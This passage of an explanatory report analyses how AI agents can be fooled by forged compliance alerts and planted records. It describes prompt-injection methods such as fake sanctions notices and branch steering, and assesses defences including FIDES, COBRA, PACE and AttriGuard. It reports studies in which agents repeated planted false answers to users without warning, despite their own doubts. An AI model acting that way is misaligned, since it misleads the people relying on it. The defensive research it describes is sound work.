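| Alerts on all five, no common cause possible | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 billion to 1 forged |
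| Alerts on all five, common cause possible | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 to 1 forged |

In the first result, the odds that the alert is genuine are only 10 to 1 before the agent looks at the other four dashboards, because both kinds of forgery would put an alert on the payee's dashboard. When the other four turn out to be clean, the agent can rule out the second kind, which doubles the odds. Clean dashboards can therefore make a forged alert more believable even though they contain no information about the payee.

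The 20 to 1 figure also assumes that a forger who uses one alert always puts it on the payee's dashboard. Someone who wants to redirect a payment has little reason to put it anywhere else, but if forgers chose a dashboard at random, the odds would be 100 to 1.

### When many alerts are genuine

The 50 billion to 1 figure is so extreme because it depends on genuine alerts being independent, and they often aren't. If OFAC blocked a bank, every payee with an account there could be affected at once. A flaw in widely used software could likewise trigger an alert for every system that runs it.

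The last row of the table allows for this by adding a genuine common cause that sets off all five alerts with probability 1 in 100,000. The odds fall to 5 to 1 in favour of forgery, so about one such set of alerts in six is genuine. The odds would be even if the common cause had a probability of 1 in 20,000, and at 1 in 10,000 the five alerts would be twice as likely to be genuine as forged.

Whether it is reasonable to suspect many simultaneous alerts depends on how often real emergencies trigger them, compared with how often forgers fabricate them. An agent that always rejects simultaneous alerts will also reject those from a real widespread emergency, when ignoring them could do the most damage.

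These odds also don't justify ignoring the alerts. With the costs in the earlier payment example, holding the payment is far cheaper on average than paying as planned, even with only a one-in-six chance that the alerts are genuine. After a single alert, holding is also cheaper than switching accounts, even at odds of 20 to 1 that the alert is genuine.

Distrusting large numbers of alerts also stops working once forgers know about it. If every forger in the example sent only one alert, the odds that a lone alert is genuine would drop from 20-to-1 to 10-to-1, and five alerts at once would almost certainly be genuine. An agent that still distrusted large numbers of alerts would then reject real emergencies and almost no forgeries.

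Researchers could fairly easily test whether agents take common causes into account. They could keep the payee's alert the same and vary the number of other alerts from none to four. In one version the extra alerts would concern unrelated problems, and in another they would all follow from a single event, such as sanctions on a bank. An agent that reasons about causes should be less suspicious in the second version, while one that reacts only to the number of alerts should be equally suspicious in both.

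### What agreement can prove

Agreement is good evidence when it comes from honest witnesses who each saw something for themselves. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, gives an example with three equally reliable witnesses, two of whom report seeing white and one black. Because the two matching reports support each other, the calculation gives 83% confidence that each of those witnesses saw what they reported, compared with 76% for the third.

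This works only to the extent that the witnesses could have made different mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for measurements whose errors are normally distributed and equally variable. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then k reports are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation, five reports are worth five. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 1.7, and with perfect correlation they are worth one.

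For payment records, the important question is whether one person could have written them all. Suppose each record has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and assume, to be cautious, that wrong records always happen to show the same wrong number. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a forger has altered every record. The probability that all k records are wrong is then

0.01ᵏ × 0.9999 + 0.0001

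This chance is about 1 in 99 for one record, 1 in 5,000 for two, and about 1 in 9,900 for three. More matching records, even a hundred, barely lower it after that, because it can't fall below the 1 in 10,000 chance of forgery. Only a record that the forger could not have altered would lower it much further.

The formula has the same form as one in *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016), a study of how rare, hidden failures limit what repeated evidence can establish. One of its examples is a computer test for prime numbers. A single run wrongly passes a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so repeating the test should soon make an error extremely unlikely. But a stray memory error could make the program pass every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of such a fault at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times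 the error rate that cryptographers aim for, and running the test more often does not reduce it.

### When agreement is too good

Gunn and colleagues also show that unanimous evidence can become less convincing as it accumulates. In their simplest example, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot was made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is right 70% of the time. But 1% of pots are contaminated and test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

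The first few positive results make a British origin more likely, and its probability reaches about 95% after five. Further positives make it less likely. An uncontaminated British pot should test negative about three times in ten, so a long run of positives suggests contamination. With Gunn and colleagues' figures, the probability of a British origin is about 62% after twenty positives in a row, and it eventually falls to 50%.

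They apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. In the data they use, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and, on their assumption that errors are random, an innocent one about 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether or not he or she is guilty, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%.

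Gunn and colleagues connect this result with an ancient Jewish legal rule. The Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. In the line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above one half. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because judges discuss a case with each other and so their verdicts are not independent.

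As in these examples, a hidden cause explains simultaneous alerts better than ordinary events do. One difference is that even two independent severe alerts would be unusual, whereas several positive tests on a British pot are expected.

Perfect agreement among records can also be slightly suspicious, because real records are often out of date. Suppose a supplier has genuinely changed banks and each of the user's five records has an 80% chance of showing the new number. All five would show it only about 33% of the time, whereas a thorough forger would change all five every time. Full agreement would therefore roughly triple the odds of forgery relative to a genuine change. With twenty records, the odds would rise by a factor of about 87. If forgery was very unlikely to begin with, it would still be unlikely after its odds tripled, so it is not foolish for an agent to accept five matching records.

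### Whether models notice a shared origin

Some models treat copies of a report as confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models short news reports containing false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
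|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

The figures are the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. Identical copies from different outlets persuaded the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that accepted the forged sanctions notice, responded more to differences in wording. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with identical copies, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. The planted routing number also appeared in several kinds of document, which may have made the records look more independent than they were.

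The note had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and no clear effect on the smaller models. A table showing that all three reports came from the same wire story reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to 1%, even with no instruction about how to treat them. So the model could use information about where reports came from, at least when someone supplied it.

The smaller models accepted the claim less often with ten copies than with three. Llama's acceptance fell from 71% to 44% and Phi-4's from 90% to 50%. The models may have become suspicious of so many copies, but there are other possible explanations. Llama's acceptance also fell to 40% when three copies appeared among seven reports on other subjects, so the longer prompt may have caused its drop. Phi-4 sometimes ran out of space before answering when it had five or ten reports, and Metales and colleagues counted those cases as not accepting the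 claim. Neither Gemini model accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

A model can recognise that two papers share an origin and still count them as separate evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on medical claims supported by several papers, some of which reported on the same clinical trial. For each of three claims, the model correctly identified which of two new papers came from an independent trial all ten times. When asked separately to weigh the evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration all five times on each claim.

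An instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error rate on two further claims from four in five to zero. The repeated runs used identical inputs, so the evidence comes from only five medical claims. Still, it suggests an agent could know that one person wrote several records and fail to use that knowledge.

In other tests, models gave considerable weight to whether reports shared an origin. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models two matching reports that came either from one original observation or from two. This difference shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. In another arrangement of the evidence, however, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by less than one point.

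The most recent models can weigh reports almost perfectly when they have all the facts. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable each report was and exactly how reports from the same source depended on each other. The table shows how many independent reports three matching reports from the same source were worth, and how Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them.

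| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight | Haiku 5.5's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights almost exactly at the two middle levels. Haiku gave three pure copies nearly as much weight as three separate reports. It ran with reasoning off, while the other two had at least some reasoning, so the models alone may not explain the difference.

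Shao and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. The instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies but worsened them when the reports' errors were independent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also became less accurate on independent reports, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. Telling an agent to treat all its records as one source would similarly make it discard good evidence, since most matching records are honest.

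An agent reading a set of company files rarely has the facts that Shao and colleagues supplied, and the text may not reveal that the files share an author. Metales and colleagues tried a detector based on similar wording, which linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the copies that a language model had reworded. A second method, which looks for names that did not appear in the earlier report, identified most of the reworded copies but only 17% of naturally occurring reports that shared a source. The researchers describe detecting sources that coordinate without copying each other as an open problem, and a forger can create such sources by writing five different documents around one false number.

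A label stating where evidence came from can also mislead models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models weigh evidence differently depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing authenticates the claim. Metales and colleagues, however, found that a false label describing copies as independent did not clearly raise any model's acceptance.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that acceptance of rumours stayed above 50% even after a majority vote among models that had read the same misleading posts.

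### When security tools disagree

The closest experiment to the routing-number case uses security software instead of company records. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) had small open models classify network traffic as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. The models saw only the verdicts and confidence levels of four detection programs. Zhang then corrupted one to three of the programs so that the corrupted programs all gave the same wrong answer.

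| Programs corrupted | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Both models, with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| One | 64–72% | 50–54% | 100% |
| Two | 29–34% | 16–21% | 89–92% |
| Three | 7–8% | 0% | 84–88% |

The figures are the percentage of correct answers, with a refusal to decide counted as an error. The ranges cover two versions of the test: in one the same programs stayed corrupted, and in the other the corrupted programs varied. Asking the models to reason step by step helped Llama when one program was corrupted, but when three were corrupted, no model without the check scored above 13%.

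In a separate test with one corrupted program, the models adopted its answer in at most 9% of cases, but they often declined to decide, even though the other three programs agreed. They declined more often when the corrupted program reported higher confidence. Qwen2.5-7B declined in 1% of cases when the reported confidence was 50% and in 13% when it was 99%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B declined more often than Qwen2.5-7B at every confidence level.

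When three programs were corrupted, the models gave the false answer in roughly half of the cases. Zhang read the explanations for these answers, and 95% cited the number of programs that agreed. Explanations are not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but the pattern matches the email attacks, in which a single outlier failed to persuade and agreeing records succeeded. The models had no other evidence about the traffic, so going with a three-to-one majority was not unreasonable, and ordinary voting methods did just as badly.

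Nothing in the agent's files contradicted the single forged sanctions notice, whereas the other three programs contradicted the single corrupted program's answer.

Zhang's remedy was a check that the corrupted programs could not influence. It compared raw traffic measurements with known examples of each traffic type to find which of the programs' answers fitted best. The system ignored the programs' reported confidence and consulted the language model only if the programs disagreed enough or the check contradicted the majority answer.

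The check accounted for nearly all of the system's accuracy. Used alone, it was right every time. A fixed rule that applied the check without a language model was also right every time with up to two corrupted programs. The language models did slightly better than the rule only when three were corrupted. Accuracy also depended on using the check to test the other answers. When Zhang instead added it to a weighted vote as a fifth vote, three corrupted programs often outvoted it, and accuracy was only 53–54%.

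Zhang's summaries of the evidence sometimes misled the model. In a pilot, he showed it a combined probability calculated from the four programs. When three of the programs were corrupted, the model followed the false answer almost every time. The combined figure contained no new evidence, but the model treated it as if it did. A report that condenses five planted records into one confident sentence might have the same effect on an agent or a person who reads it.

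These results come from laboratory traffic recorded in 2017 and from models far smaller than the best current ones, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. The corrupted programs were also not trying to fool the check. When Zhang deliberately mislabelled between 5% and 30% of the check's reference examples, its accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. The system then repeated the check's mistakes, even when all four programs were working properly and had the right answer.

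## Defences that check the alert or limit what it can change

A filter that reads only the text of a forged sanctions notice cannot tell it from a genuine one, but other defences do not rely on the text alone. The agent can check with the institution that supposedly issued the notice. The software around the agent can refuse to pay an account number that came from a web page, or test what caused the agent to propose the payment. It can also require a person to approve the payment. Hardly anyone has tested these defences on compliance alerts, so their value against the forged notice is mostly inferred from results on other attacks.

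### Asking the institution named in the alert

A check proves little if the agent contacts the institution through a link or phone number on the page. A forger chooses where the page's links lead, and can send the agent to a site that confirms the freeze even if there isn't one. The developer could instead store the address of OFAC's sanctions search and a contact at the user's bank in the agent's settings. After reading the notice, the agent would use only these to look up the supplier's name and ask the bank whether anything prevents a payment to account X.

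The agent could look up a security advisory's CVE number in the public catalogue. But a forger can cite a real flaw, so a match would not show that anyone had stolen the user's key. It would be better to ask the service that issued the key whether it was stolen.

A search that finds nothing may not settle the matter either. In the earlier payment example, a hold cost $500 and the penalty for paying a frozen account was $400,000. Suppose the agent gives the notice a 50% chance of being genuine. Suppose also that a name search never flags an innocent supplier but misses 5% of real prohibitions, such as those on unlisted companies that blocked persons own. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the notice is genuine falls to

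(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 4.8%

The expected penalty for paying X is then about $19,000, so the agent should keep holding the payment and ask the bank or the user. If the check missed only one real prohibition in a thousand, the expected penalty would be about $400, and paying X would be cheaper than holding the payment.

### What a second look is worth

Agents usually try to check their work but often miss errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten command-line agents tried to check 99.5% of their complete answers. On average, the checks caught 61% of the wrong answers, and the agents repaired about half of the errors they caught, so roughly three in ten wrong answers ended up right.

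Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, studied what makes a check succeed. In their benchmark, ToxicBench, an agent answers questions about small data tables. A tool runs correctly, but the benchmark alters its result before the agent sees it. For example, the tool finds that Store B had the highest revenue, but the agent reads that Store A did. The table still contains the right answer, and no error message appears.

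They ran 118 tasks with a GPT model on three scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Tasks solved with true results | Tasks solved with altered results | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph ReAct | 99% | 67% | 32 |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 |

The drops understate the harm to agents that saw a false result, because in 14% to 26% of the runs the software didn't alter anything the agent read.

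Tao and Yin then compared ways of giving the agent a second attempt, this time with Claude Haiku 4.5. A single attempt solved 89% of the tasks. A fresh second attempt, with no mention of checking, solved all of them. When the second attempt instead received the first answer and an instruction to verify it, the agent solved 90%, and a checklist of common errors raised that to 97%.

The software altered only the first suitable result, so any later attempt could read true data. The automatic scoring also seems to have been unfair to the verifying agent. On 20 tasks that people marked by hand, the verifying agent and the fresh attempt both got everything right. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that agents should retry rather than verify.

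In a smaller experiment by Tao and Yin, whether agents could correct a false result depended on whether the new data were true. The agents started from a false result on 24 tasks and either retried or reviewed their answer, with two runs of each method per task. When true data were available, 48 of 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews succeeded. All retries and reviews failed when the new data were also false.

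Agents have more trouble correcting a false result when later results can also be false. In 1,572 runs, the software altered each suitable result with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of these runs, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check returned altered data, so most of these agents had not ignored good evidence. The other 23 each included at least one unaltered check, but the researchers could automatically match only one of those to the right answer.

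An agent that reloads a forged sanctions page, or opens a second page by the same forger, is in the same position. Rereading the payee file does not help either because, unlike the original table in ToxicBench, it does not contain the answer. The equivalent of that table is OFAC's list or the bank's own record, and no experiment has given an agent access to either while showing it a forged alert.

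### Noticing a problem and carrying on

A successful check helps only if it changes what the agent does. Tao and Yin cite a study of financial advice, *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), in which checks often did not change the agent's behaviour. *AgentDrift* replayed real conversations about investments with both true and manipulated market data. With manipulated data, seven models recommended products too risky for the client in 65% to 93% of turns, and none openly questioned the data in any of the 1,563 turns.

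A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight models and tests several remedies. Asking the model to verify its own advice failed because it consulted the same manipulated data. A stronger remedy compared the tool's data with what the model had learned in training. On one leading model, this comparison flagged contamination in 99% to 100% of turns, yet the recommendations suited the client no better overall. The researchers conclude that the model's decisions continue to depend on the false data after a warning.

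Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, observed something similar in web searches. When they put a plausible false answer into the search results, fourteen models repeated it 68% of the time on average. Even on questions the models could answer correctly without searching, they repeated the false answer 56% of the time. Some reasoning traces contained doubts about the false answer, or even the right answer, but the agent still gave the user the false one without a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 and three other leading models, tested on fewer questions, repeated the false answer about half the time.

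Instructions to verify reduced the problem in that study for web search, delegated summaries and code execution, with little loss of accuracy when the tools gave correct output. Labelling a search result's reliability as low helped somewhat. An instruction to verify is therefore worth including, but the model still makes the final decision and may notice a problem and carry on anyway.

The scaffold could make that decision instead. If the payment software received the result of the sanctions search or the bank's answer, it could refuse to send money until the check found no problem, whatever the agent had concluded. In Zhang's experiment with corrupted security tools, a fixed rule that applied an independent check also provided nearly all the benefit without a language model.

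### Following an account number back to its source

Information-flow control enforces rules based on where data came from. The software labels each piece of data, carries the label along when the agent uses the data, and checks it before any important action. CaMeL, which resisted rewritten attacks but left many tasks unfinished, works this way. So does FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed at Microsoft and describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

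In the simplest version, data are either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything made from both is untrusted. If ⊔ stands for combining labels, then

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

The software allows a payment only if

(label of the decision to pay) ⊔ (label of the account number) ⊔ (label of the amount) = T

A more detailed version labels each item with everyone who could have written it. If the agent derives a number from a treasurer's file and a web page, the number's label lists both the treasurer and the page's author.

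The forged sanctions notice would pass through FIDES roughly as follows:

1. The software labels the user's request and the payee file as trusted, and the web page as untrusted.
2. It stores the page's text in a variable, which is a named container. The model that plans the work sees the variable's name but not the text.
3. If the planning model needs to know something about the page, it sends a question to a second model. That model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.
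4. The planning model proposes a payment. The software fills in any variables and looks up their labels.
5. If the account number came from the page, the software refuses the call before it reaches the bank.

The second step prevents a lot of needless blocking. Without it, the web page's text would enter the planning model's context, and everything the model did afterwards would count as untrusted. Just opening the page would then stop the agent from paying even the correct account X.

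The fixed format in the third step limits how much information the page can contribute. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, while a random ten-digit account number carries about 33. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept the one-bit answer in an important decision, since an attacker can do little with it.

That one bit can still stop a payment. If the planning model queries the second model about whether the page reports a problem with the supplier, the forged notice will lead the second model to output yes, and the agent will hold the payment. The attacker can therefore block a payment to account X without being able to redirect it to account Y. The agent makes no payment call, so the software has nothing to inspect.

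Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of tracking restricts direct flows of data but not indirect ones, in which data affect what the agent chooses to do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example from CaMeL. When a program skips a step because of something it read, CaMeL doesn't label what that step would have changed. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) states more generally that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone". Blocking that influence entirely would also prevent a web page with a genuine sanctions notice from stopping a payment.

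The labels also have to be right. In the email attack with five agreeing records, the false routing number was already in the user's files, so software that treated every local file as trusted would have let it through. Labels that recorded who could have written each file might have allowed the software to block the number, provided they showed that an outsider had write access.

### What the tracking costs

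With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against FIDES as well, so the protection comes from the checks, not from hiding the text.

With the checks switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent, which shows how much the extra machinery reduced performance. With the checks on for both agents, FIDES completed 8% more tasks when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The basic agent lost many tasks because the checks blocked it as soon as it had read anything untrusted, so these gains do not mean that security made the agent more capable.

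CaMeL has done worse in other researchers' tests. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AttriGuard* that it reduced the share of completed tasks by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent. It also left most tasks unfinished in Chang and colleagues' test with rewritten attacks. These results come from different models and tasks, so CaMeL's effect on task completion and token use probably depends heavily on the work. CaMeL plans before it reads anything, which suits a routine payment better than an open-ended investigation.

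### Steering an agent down an approved path

An agent that operates a screen cannot plan every click in advance, so its plan needs branches, such as what to do if a login page appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and describes "branch steering", an attack that these branches make possible. The attacker changes what the agent sees so that it takes a harmful path already in its plan. For example, if the plan included using an alternative account when the usual one was frozen, a forged alert about a freeze would make the agent take that branch.

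*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such attacks and a defence called COBRA. In a test of 74 attacks, 87.8% succeeded against the adapted version of CaMeL, almost as many as against an ordinary agent (90.5%). CaMeL's plan was fixed in advance, but the values that went into it could still change.

COBRA writes the plan from the user's request and approved descriptions of websites and tools, then limits what each branch of the plan can do. A payment branch might allow only one bank and one account number. Separate software checks every outgoing request against those limits. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and kept 97% of the adapted CaMeL's performance on harmless tasks.

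If neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied an important value, COBRA asks the user for it before starting work. It did so in 20 of the 22 cases where the request left one out, and in none of the 11 where the request was complete. COBRA is also meant to ask when permission to act depends on something that only an untrusted page could show. For example, if a treasurer told it to pay a supplier unless the account was frozen, COBRA might ask the treasurer a question before the agent opened any dashboard.

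Because COBRA relies on asking questions, whether it can finish a task depends on the user's answer. In a follow-up on 11 tasks, when a simulated user supplied the missing value, COBRA completed 10 of the harmless versions and no attack succeeded. When the user told it to use the record on file, it completed none, although it stopped safely each time. This would inconvenience a treasury team that keeps its account numbers in a payee file.

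COBRA can also substantially reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. With Claude Sonnet 5 doing both the planning and the clicking, it completed 140 of 361 computer tasks, compared with 184 for an ordinary agent using the same model. With Kimi K2.5, the figures were 92 and 152. Each agent had up to five attempts per task. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of planning for screens the model has not yet seen.

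They also state that the software does not establish whether a branch's condition is true. COBRA can ensure that a "frozen" branch never pays Y, but if the plan selects the branch based on a dashboard, a forged notice can still send the agent down the branch that puts the payment on hold.

A second recent design, *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), interferes less with ordinary work. It checks each tool call just before the call runs, recording where every argument came from and comparing the call's effects with what the user's own request authorises. Text from a web page or from the model cannot extend that authority. On eight benchmarks, PACE lowered the task completion rate by at most three percentage points, and all 30 reduced-scale attempts to find an attack that bypassed it failed.

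The practical version that Li and colleagues tested can restore a blocked call, so their strongest formal guarantees do not fully cover it. For the sanctions notice, the outcome would also depend heavily on the request. If the user had named account X, a payment to Y would clearly exceed the request. If the user had named only the supplier, the software would need its own trusted way to find the supplier's account number.

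### Restrictions that miss a changed payee

Some defences that sound similar would probably let the replacement through. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tool-Guard to counter misleading tool descriptions. Tool-Guard checks whether each argument of a tool call has a basis in the user's request or in earlier tool results. A forged web page is a tool result, so account Y would have a basis, though an untrustworthy one.

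CLAWGUARD, from Zhao and colleagues, derives rules from the user's task and asks the user to confirm them before the agent calls any tool. The rules cover which tools and commands the agent may run, which files it may open and which network addresses it may contact. A payment to Y uses the same tool and the same bank as a payment to X, so these rules would not distinguish the two unless someone added a rule for account numbers.

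Sandboxing, which confines an agent to certain files and network connections, has the same weakness. Wei and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 on NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw. Web attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 20.0% on ordinary OpenClaw. In that benchmark, an attack can succeed just by getting a false value into an email draft, which no network restriction would prevent.

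### Testing what caused a payment

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues propose, tests whether outside text caused the agent to propose a tool call. The software replays that step with the outside text rewritten to remove anything that might steer the agent while keeping the information it needs. It holds the agent's earlier actions fixed so that only the rewriting can change the result. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the software treats the original call as caused by an injection.

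In tests with fixed attacks, AttriGuard blocked every attack, but agents completed about 3% fewer tasks and used twice as many tokens. Attackers who knew the defence and could keep adjusting their text succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with AttriGuard, and between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time against the other defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

It is uncertain whether AttriGuard would catch a payment to Y. The user asked the agent to pay the supplier, so the replay should produce a payment too, and detection depends on whether the account number changes. If the rewriting removes the notice, the agent will pay X in the replay, and the software should detect the difference. If the rewriting keeps the notice as relevant information about the account, the agent may choose Y again, and the payment will pass.

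The second outcome is a real possibility because He and colleagues expect outside text to supply evidence and values in legitimate work, and an account's legal status is evidence that a careful agent needs. They do intend to catch attacks that change only the arguments of an authorised call, and they describe these as harder to stop than attacks that add a new action.

In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page may legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol would be an attack. Similarly, a sanctions notice may determine whether the supplier gets paid today, but a payment to account Y would be an attack. A needless hold is like an email that goes to Bob instead of Alice because the page was forged. The user's instructions allow for that outcome, so AttriGuard would have no reason to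 object. AttriGuard also examines only tool calls, so it has nothing to check when an agent simply stops.

A causal test can also fail if it removes the user's request instead of the outside text. MELON removes the request and flags a call if the agent still makes it. An agent that read a sanctions notice with no payment to make would probably not pay anyone, so the test would attribute a payment to Y to the user's request. MELON's failures against Chang and colleagues' rewritten attacks suggest that this weakness exists in practice.

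He et al. also exclude attacks that only change what the agent writes. If Sonnet 4.6 gave its report to a vice president as an ordinary answer, AttriGuard would not cover the false fingerprint in it.

### What an approver needs to see

Requiring a person to approve the payment can fail for the same reason the agent did. Suppose the screen shows the notice and a button to approve the "verified replacement". The approver then has the same evidence as the agent: an official name, a plausible legal problem and a way to finish the job. The screen doesn't show that the warning and the new number came from the same web page. People already lose money to invoice fraud because of similar evidence.

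A more useful screen would show the change to the payment and where it came from:

| What the screen shows | In the sanctions case | Why the approver needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The old value | Account X, from the payee file and last used for the previous invoice | Reveals that the payment is about to go somewhere new |
| The new value | Account Y, which the user has never paid | Lets the approver compare it with the supplier's own records |
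| The source of the change | A web page the agent opened today, with its address | Shows that no bank or supplier supplied the number |
| The result of any independent check | No answer from the bank yet | Separates what someone has confirmed from what the page states |

The payment software should fill in this screen from its own records, because an agent that has accepted the notice might describe Y as a verified account. He and colleagues also warn that a compromised model can invent reasons for its actions. Provenance tracking would supply the third row automatically, so it is useful even if a company does not want software to block payments by itself.

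If the only choices are to accept or cancel the change, a worried approver may accept it just to avoid breaking the law. Holding the payment while someone calls the bank should be as easy as approving it, and the screen should take the bank's phone number from the company's records.

COBRA suggests asking the treasurer for the supplier's account number instead of for permission. A treasurer who has to enter the number will probably consult the payee file or the supplier, while one who only has to click "approve" may not consult anything. A real treasurer might still copy the number from the forged notice if it is open in another window, and Zingrillo and colleagues did not simulate that mistake.

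Frequent approval requests would weaken any of these screens. Costa and colleagues note that approval prompts can lead to "confirmation fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve, and that attackers can deceive the approver directly. CLAWGUARD passes a call to the user whenever its rules give no clear answer, which could happen often in varied work. A company could keep requests rare by asking only when a payee's account or a credential is about to change. No study has yet compared how approvers respond to a forged alert on different versions of the screen.

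### Which defences have met a forged alert

Of these defences, only NemoClaw has a result on the attacks that included forged compliance pages, and that result combines all the web attacks. The closest test of the other defences, by He and colleagues, used an injected text that presented data theft as an audit requirement. PromptArmor did not detect it, but that text told the agent to send data to an outside address, whereas the sanctions notice only reported a hold and listed another account.

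For the rest, the likely effect on the sanctions example follows from how each defence works:

| Defence | Payment to account Y | Needless hold on account X | Test on compliance alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check with the issuer or bank | Stops it if software enforces the answer | Ends it once a reliable answer arrives | None |
| FIDES | Stops it if the labels are right | Allows it | None |
| COBRA | Stops it if the plan limits payment to X | Allows it, but may ask the user beforehand | None |
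| PACE | Stops it if the request fixes the payee | Allows it | None |
| AttriGuard | May stop it, depending on the rewriting | Allows it | None |
| NemoClaw | Unlikely to stop it | Allows it | Web attacks as a group, with no clear benefit |
| Human approval | Stops it if the approver sees the change and its source | Lets the approver end it | None |

A direct test would need a model that accepts the forged notice when it has no defence. Researchers could give the model the same payment with a forged notice, a genuine notice and no notice, and record whether it paid X, paid Y or held the payment. The genuine notices are essential because a defence that made the agent ignore every alert would get a perfect score on the forged ones.
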